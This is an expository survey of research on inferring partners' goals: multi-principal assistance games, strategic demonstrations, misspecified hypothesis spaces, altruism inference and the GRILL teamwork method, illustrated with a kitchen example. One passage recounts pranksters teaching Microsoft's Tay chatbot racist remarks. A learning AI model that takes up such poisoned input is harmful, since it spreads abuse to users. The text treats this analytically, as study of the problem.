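A helper with two colleagues may share part of her goal with each of them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that works for several people and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so no one's goal exactly matches the robot's. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues followed up this work later the same year in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020).

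Even honest partners can then fail to show the robot what to do. The later paper gives an example with two people and three actions, which could be three dishes.

| | Soup | Omelette | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cook | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second cook | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The omelette is best for the two cooks together, but if they choose perfectly, one always makes soup and the other always makes salad, so a helper watching them would never see an omelette. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot which first watches and then commits to one action has no regret when it works for a single perfectly rational person. With several people, some combinations of preferences make its regret grow in proportion to time. With these two cooks, it would grow by 0.2 a night. Occasional mistakes by the cooks would help, because a noisily rational cook makes his second choice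 more often than his third, which lets the robot learn how he ranks them.

Partners also have a reason to exaggerate. A common form of IRL looks for a reward under which the robot's expected features match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose one cook wants 2 grams of salt in the soup and another wants 6. If both are honest, the robot settles on 4. But the second cook can get 6 by demonstrating 10, since the average of 2 and 10 is 6. In general, if $\phi_i^*$ stands for the feature totals that person $i$ wants from the robot, and there are $N$ people, person $i$ should aim to demonstrate

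$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\phi_i^* - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\tau_j).$$

The best demonstration depends on what everyone else does, so the first cook will probably respond by leaving out salt. Fickinger and colleagues show that a person can compute the closest achievable trajectory in polynomial time, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the robot.

A gridworld experiment in the first paper suggests that how much two partners' goals overlap affects whether one misleads the other. The reward had three features, and the second person's weights were (0.9, 1, 0). When the first person's weights were (1, 0, 0), the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person's weights were (0, 0, 1), so that the two had no goal in common, the best demonstration the researchers could find for the second person was a misleading one. The experiment gives only one example of each case.

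A better way of combining the demonstrations would not remove the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that almost every method of group choice gives somebody a reason to misrepresent what they want. Fickinger and colleagues apply his result to demonstrations that matter little to the people giving them. If the robot chooses among three or more trajectories without using chance or letting one person decide, at least one person has no strategy that is best whatever the others do, and methods that use chance do little better.

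One possible remedy is to make the demonstration itself matter to the person giving it. Suppose three cooks each vote for a dish, and the robot makes the winner, picking at random in a tie. One cook values soup at 0.5, omelette at 0.4 and salad at 0.1, and the others have voted for omelette and salad. An honest vote for soup causes a three-way tie worth 1/3 to her on average, while a vote for omelette gets her 0.4, so she votes for omelette. Now suppose she votes by making a dish and eating it. Counting both the dish she eats and the one the robot makes, soup is worth $0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83$ to her and omelette is worth $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$, so she honestly chooses soup.

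Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, with three voters and three options, people could gain from lying for one third of possible preferences if they only announce a vote, and for one ninth if they must also receive the option they vote for once. The first paper gives a smaller reduction, but a direct calculation agrees with these figures. People gain less from lying when the demonstration itself matters more. In their gridworld, the strategic person became honest once the demonstration counted about 100 times as much as the robot's later behaviour, and the total reward for both people rose.

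Fickinger and colleagues see the same problem in Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from what users wrote to it, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had bad consequences for the writers. Nobody tested this, but the pranksters certainly weren't demonstrating a goal they shared with Microsoft.

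Serious consequences make a partner less likely to lie through its actions, but when the goal is shared, they also make the partner less likely to teach through them. In the paperclip game, the human should teach by making one of each item for 11% of the possible values of $\theta$. If the items the human makes counted 100 times as much, that would fall to about 3%, because departing from expert behaviour would lose more reward.

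Even demonstrations that require the cook to give something up don't reveal the omelette. Both papers therefore propose a robot that carries out a person's choice only the first time they make it. Once a cook has had his soup, he gains nothing by asking for it again, so he asks for his second favourite. With $M$ possible actions, the best achievable total reward is at most about $\sqrt{M \log M}$ times what this method earns, ignoring constants. This guarantee is loose, and the method makes people spend some of their turns on dishes they like less.

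### Behaviour that no goal on the list explains

A partner with a different goal sometimes acts in ways that don't fit any goal the learner has considered. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things a person might care about doesn't include distance from the table. Like the helper whose list had no omelette on it, the robot can still become confident that the person's goal is one on its list.

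Their remedy is to treat the rationality $\beta$ as unknown and infer it together with the goal:

$$P(\theta, \beta \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta)\, P(\theta, \beta).$$

If a listed goal explains the person's behaviour well, the learner estimates a high $\beta$ for that goal. If the estimate is low for every listed goal, meaning the person seems to be acting almost at random, the list is probably missing their actual goal.

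Suppose the colleague is braising lettuce in butter, which is on neither the soup list nor the salad list, and the helper sees him melt butter ten times and wash lettuce ten times. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, she stays at even odds between soup and salad and does not notice a problem. But these actions are about 11 times as likely from someone choosing at random as from a cook with $\beta = 1$ who wants either dish. A helper who also infers $\beta$ would notice that neither dish explains his actions.

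Bobu and colleagues say that the robot can still infer the right goal with this method when that goal is on the list. The method can slow the robot down, though. Suppose the helper starts out thinking it equally likely that her colleague has $\beta = 1$ or is acting at random. After three lettuces she is 78% sure that he wants salad, instead of 95%, and after six she is 91% sure, instead of more than 99%. If the goal is shared and she has to act early, this delay is a disadvantage.

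A low $\beta$ is also ambiguous, because a trainee who wants soup but keeps picking up the wrong thing looks much like a skilled cook making something else. Bobu and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, in which the robot takes an unlisted goal for a little noise. This becomes more likely as the list grows, because a long list usually contains a goal that fits the behaviour so far. They think only a lot more varied input can solve this. They tested the method only on arm movements with a few possible preferences.

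The test's main weakness for the first premise is that it checks whether the learner can explain the partner's behaviour, not whose goal the partner is pursuing. The colleague taking salad home washes lettuce exactly as a cook with an order for salad would. He passes the test because his $\beta$ is high and his goal is on the list.

### How much a partner cares about others

Sharing a goal can be a matter of degree. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, suppose that each agent has rewards of its own, $r_i$, and puts some weight $\lambda_i$ on everyone else's. For two agents, the first one acts to maximise

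$$R_1 = r_1 + \lambda_1 r_2.$$

An agent with $\lambda = 0$ is indifferent to its partner's payoff. If both agents have $\lambda = 1$, they maximise the same sum, so they have a common payoff. If both have $\lambda = -1$, each gains exactly what the other loses, as the thief and the guard do. The learner can estimate $\lambda$ instead of assuming that the partner shares its goal.

One partnership is usually not enough to estimate it from. Suppose a cook always grates cheese while working beside someone who makes soup. He may enjoy grating cheese, or he may want the soup to turn out well. If the cheese is worth 1 to the soup maker, and his behaviour suggests that grating is worth 1 to him, all the learner knows is that

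$$r + \lambda \times 1 = 1.$$

Suppose he now works beside someone who makes salad and has no use for cheese. Then $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$ if he goes on grating, and $r = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ if he stops.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. The learner can identify every $\lambda$ exactly, and every agent's own rewards up to a constant, if it sees each agent in two groups where the other members' behaviour changes the effects of that agent's actions in sufficiently different ways. In the best case, this takes three different groups and one more agent than the game needs. The proof assumes unlimited data from agents that respond noisily but correctly to one another. It also assumes that the agents know each other's rewards and that each one has the same $\lambda$ for everybody. A cook who helps his friends and ignores new staff would break the last assumption, and a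 new helper is the person most likely to be misled by his behaviour.

Their practical method estimates how each agent behaves, then looks for rewards and weights under which that behaviour is close to a good response to the others, so the agents don't have to respond to each other as precisely. One test used a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, with three chefs who worked in pairs. The first got a reward for delivering dishes, the second for cooking and delivering them, and the third for cooking them. All were indifferent or slightly hostile to each other, with $\lambda$ between −0.25 and 0. The researchers gave the method 1,000 recorded trajectories, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs.

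They then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and could be set to any level of altruism. The table compares this partner with a similar one based on an earlier inference method, MAMQL, and with a behavioural clone. Random guessing would give an altruism error of 1. The last column is the gap between the human chef's result and what a partner with the true rewards would have achieved, so lower is better.

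| Method | Altruism error | Error in the chef's result |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| One pair | 0.076 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, one pair | 0.080 | 0.450 |
| Behavioural clone | – | 0.548 |

The chefs in this test were also programs. Making the MAMQL partner more altruistic didn't help the chef, and sometimes made things worse, because the partner was helping with something that wasn't the chef's goal.

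The altruism errors are larger than they look. The method allowed $\lambda$ to range from −5 to 5, and if random guesses cover that range, an error of 0.008 means the estimate of $\lambda$ is off by roughly 0.3. That is accurate enough to distinguish an indifferent partner from one with a common payoff, but not from a slightly hostile one. The error from a single pair means the estimate is off by 0.8 or more, which could make an indifferent partner appear fully cooperative.

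More groups did not always help as much. In random three-player games, a second method from the same paper assumed that the agents responded to one another exactly as the theory describes, as the simulated agents did. Its altruism error was 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. A learner with the right model of its partners may therefore need only one group, but real partners are unlikely to fit the model as well as the simulated agents did.

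If the goal was shared all along, the learner mostly loses the time spent watching the partner work with other people. A helper on her first shift has only one colleague to watch and one evening to do it. Even a patient observer with a fixed number of recordings has fewer recordings of each group as the number of groups grows.

### Deciding whether to cooperate at all

A learner that receives its own rewards can learn from experience when cooperation helps. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* extends ad hoc teamwork to partners whose goals may overlap with the learner's completely, partly or not at all. A goal is worth pursuing if the learner wants it and can either reach it alone or find a teammate who wants it too.

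The paper uses two gridworlds, each with a learner and one teammate. In *cooperative reaching*, each corner has a goal, and both agents have to go to the same corner to earn anything there. Each corner is worth 1 to the agents that want it and 0 to the others. A tile in the centre is worth 0.2 and needs only one agent. An agent that steps on any of these tiles can't leave, so it has to choose a tile in advance. In *level-based foraging*, the agents collect apples, oranges and plums, and some of the fruit is too heavy for one agent. The learner sees a noisy signal of what its teammate wants.

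The proposed method, GRILL, has two stages. In the first, it learns skills from recordings of other agents pursuing various goals. One neural network gives each stretch of behaviour a label, and another predicts the actions from the situation and the label. The networks receive no information about the goals, but a label that represents a goal makes the actions easier to predict. The second network then provides one skill for each label. In the second stage, the agent uses reinforcement learning with its own reward to learn which label to choose.

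This separates the first premise from the fifth. The way to reach an apple is the same for everyone, so the learner can copy it from an agent that wants apples even if the learner wants plums. Whether to go for apples depends on what the learner and its current teammate want, so the learner uses its own reward to decide, as in PsiPhi-learning.

The researchers compared GRILL with ordinary PPO and with two methods that also model the teammate: LIAM, which predicts what the teammate will see and do, and OMG, which predicts what the teammate is trying to reach. They trained each method 20 times and tested every trained agent on 1,000 episodes for each degree of goal overlap. GRILL had the highest average return throughout, by a wide margin in foraging. In cooperative reaching, all the methods came close to an agent with full knowledge of everyone's goals when at least some goals overlapped,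 but did much worse when none overlapped. Without overlap, PPO agents went to the centre, which was the right choice, less than 30% of the time. Otherwise they went to a corner and waited for a teammate who had no reason to go there.

In foraging, GRILL pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, whether or not the teammate shared them. But when goals did overlap, making the shared-intent assumption at least partly true, GRILL was too cautious and settled for fruit it could collect alone slightly more often than the other three methods did. It still earned more than they did, because they wasted much of their effort on fruit that was worth nothing to them or that they couldn't collect.

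A second version, GRILL-M, also learns to predict the teammate's actions. In foraging, the benefit depends on how clearly the learner can see what its teammate wants.

| Signal of the teammate's goals | Gain in average return from modelling the teammate |
|---|---|
| Slightly noisy (variance 0.05) | 5.5% |
| Very noisy (variance 1.0) | 95.2% |
| None | 142.6% |

In cooperative reaching, the extra modelling made no noticeable difference. The researchers suggest that an agent walking towards a corner makes its goal obvious, while in foraging the same movement could be towards any of several pieces of fruit. Similarly, a helper who can read the order ticket on her colleague's board has little need to study his movements to find out whether they are working on the same dish, but without the ticket she has to rely mostly on what he does.

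### Keeping the assumption as a default

The helper usually has good reason to believe the goal is shared before she sees any onions. The restaurant pays her colleague to cook for its customers, it is the middle of dinner, and he is not on his break. Evidence like this should set her confidence at 80%, or raise it to 99%.

She then has to decide whether to act on it. In the earlier example, she chooses between making dressing, which is worth 1 if the order is salad and 0 if it is soup, and setting out bowls, which is worth 0.8 either way. After three lettuces, dressing is worth 0.95 on average if they share a goal and 0.5 if his salad has nothing to do with the order. Making dressing instead of setting out bowls therefore gains her 0.15 if they share a goal and loses her 0.3 if they don't, so she should make it if a shared goal is more than about two-thirds likely.

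Too much doubt leads to losses that watching him can't prevent. If she thinks the probability that they share a goal is less than 60%, dressing is never worth as much as 0.8 to her, however many lettuces he washes. She will set out bowls every night, and if the orders he works on are hers too, she loses between 0.15 and 0.2 each time. She loses even more if she treats him as an opponent and assumes that he would wash lettuce whatever the order was, because she then learns nothing from him, even when he washes it early to show her that the order is salad.

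The threshold depends on the stakes. In cooperative reaching, going to a corner earns 1 if the teammate comes and going to the centre earns 0.2, so trying to cooperate is the better choice whenever the teammate is more than 20% likely to come. A network defender may lose a great deal by trusting the wrong visitor once, so its threshold should be far higher than two-thirds.

A learner that can see its own rewards may do almost as well without assuming a shared goal, as in the StarCraft test by Mao and colleagues. The helper sees no rewards, so the easiest way for her to check the assumption is usually to consult another source of information about the order, such as the waiter.
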